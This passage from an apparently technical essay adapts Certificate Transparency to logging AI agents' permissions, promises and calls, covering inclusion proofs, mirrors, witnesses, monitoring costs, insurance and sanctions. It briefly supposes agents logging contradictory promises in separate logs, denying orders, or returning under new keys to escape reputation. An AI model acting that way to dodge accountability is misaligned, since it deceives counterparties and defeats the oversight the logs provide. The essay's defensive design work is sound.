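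The history of Certificate Transparency offers a partial answer. Chrome began enforcing logging in 2018, and Firefox followed more than six years later. The rule needed one relying party that CAs could not ignore. For agent logs, that party might be a payment network, as Figuera hoped, or a large marketplace or a company that hosts many agents. It would need a reason to require logging, and a card issuer that has to refund fraudulent purchases might have one.

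Such a company could demand proof that the agent's permission is in a log, without requiring an entry for every action. A certificate is also a kind of permission. The CA logs it once, and nobody logs the many connections that depend on it. With a log of permissions, the café could discover one that somebody else had issued in its name, which is the closest equivalent of a rogue certificate. The log would not show what an agent did with a genuine permission. Sello covers that by logging each call, which requires far more entries.

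Forced logging suits promises better than actions, because the person who receives a promise benefits from the log. A buyer with proof that a seller's lowest-price promise was logged can search the log for promises that contradict it, so buyers have their own reason to ignore unlogged promises. This works only if the log can prove that its list of the seller's promises is complete.

### Proofs, spare logs and witnesses

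The Trillian project advises against SCTs as the default for new systems, because an SCT is only a promise to log something and somebody has to check that the promise is kept. An agent log should return an inclusion proof instead, so the agent has to wait for it. Sigsum's early design took up to ten minutes to produce a cosigned checkpoint and deliberately excluded uses such as instant certificate issuance. Valsorda's later keyserver takes less than a second. A one-second wait wouldn't matter for a supply contract, but it would badly slow an agent that makes hundreds of small calls. If the owner logs the agent's permission in advance, one proof can cover all the calls made under it.

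How much a believer checks before acting can also depend on the amount at stake. In Trillian's terms, the believer may "trust but verify", acting at once and leaving the verifier to check later, or "verify before use". A supplier might fill a €50 order immediately but ask the café to confirm a €50,000 order first. Once the café has confirmed, the log is useful mainly as evidence in a later dispute.

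Redundancy carries over only with changes. Websites keep working when a certificate log fails because each certificate has SCTs from several logs. Agents would need similar protection, since an outage would stop them from using services that demanded proofs. But if an agent could choose among separate logs, it could put a promise in one and a contradictory promise in another, and someone reading only one of them would not see the contradiction.

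Separate logs also multiply the number of entries to read. Merkle Tree Certificates avoid this by using identical mirrors of each CA's own log. In a 2025 talk, DeBlasio estimated that this design, by Benjamin and colleagues, could reduce the number of entries across the whole system by a factor of up to 28. Mirrors would suit agent logs for the same reason. But mirrors can't accept new entries when the main log breaks, so each log would need a successor ready to take over.

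Witnesses carry over unchanged, since they don't read the entries and their work barely grows with the number of actions. They guard against dishonest operators. Nearly all the known failures of certificate logs were accidents, but some agent proposals would have one platform issue the agents' identities and run the log that records them, and that platform would have more reason to hide entries than most operators of certificate logs do. Witnesses would stop it from showing a false history to some readers, but they would still cosign a log that contained a forged permission.

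### Who would read the entries, and who would pay

The volume of agent actions threatens monitoring more than any other part of the design. About 18 services as busy as the one in Figuera's example would produce as much data each day as someone must now download to read every entry in all the certificate logs, including duplicates. Without a map that can prove its search results are complete, each owner would have to download everything.

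Encryption makes it harder to share the work of monitoring. One company can read the certificate logs for thousands of domain owners because the entries are public. A company that monitored encrypted receipts would need its customers' keys, and would know everything their agents bought. Owners could decrypt their own receipts with little effort if a map supplied the complete set, much as messaging apps check their users' keys. They would still need a record of what they had ordered to check the receipts against.

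Permissions and promises are less of a burden to log and check than individual calls. An agent might make thousands of calls under one permission, so a log of permissions would grow with the number of agents and renewals, not the number of calls. Anyone could check public promises for contradictions, so one volunteer or researcher could do it for everybody, as Ayer does for Go modules.

Somebody still has to pay for the checking that volunteers won't do. *CrudiTEE* (2024), a design for cryptocurrency wallets that run in protected hardware, includes a version for CAs with insurance and bounties. When a monitor detects an unauthorised certificate, the domain's owner can file a claim. The scheme requires signed DNS records as evidence of what the owner authorised. An insurer of agents would need similar evidence. It could pay for a contradictory promise or an order above the limit, because the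 signed entries prove the fault. If it paid whenever an owner denied placing an order, owners could order goods, deny it and collect.

Google is considering whether to have companies that want to issue its new certificates prove themselves first by running mirrors and DCV Monitors. In the test programme that Clements described, every participant has to contribute a mirror that all the others can use. A marketplace for agents could similarly require platforms that want access to check one another's logs. Because the platforms compete, they would have a motive to find faults and perhaps to exaggerate them. Signed entries limit the exaggeration when the fault is visible in the entries.

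### Sanctions and replaceable identities

Distrust works against CAs because they can't easily start again. When Google stopped trusting new certificates from two CAs in August 2025, it cited a pattern of compliance failures and broken commitments to improve. It could establish that pattern only because the companies had kept the same identities for years. Valsorda said in his 2024 talk that "transparency is about reputation staking", but an agent that can return with a new key has no reputation at stake.

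The sanction would therefore have to fall on someone with more to lose, such as the agent's owner or the platform that vouches for the agent. If a service refused all of a platform's agents, the platform would have a strong reason to screen its customers, but honest owners who used the platform would be punished too. Browser makers faced the same problem when they decided to stop trusting Symantec's certificates, and they phased in the change to give Symantec's customers time to move. Agent owners could move to another platform only if their permissions and their agents' records were not tied to the old one.

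Any sanction also requires evidence of who was at fault, and service-signed receipts don't always provide it. In Figuera's design, the agent presents a token but signs nothing. If a receipt shows an order that the café's agent denies making, the café can't tell from the receipt whether the agent or the supplier is lying. If the agent also had to sign each request, a supplier could not forge an order without the agent's key.
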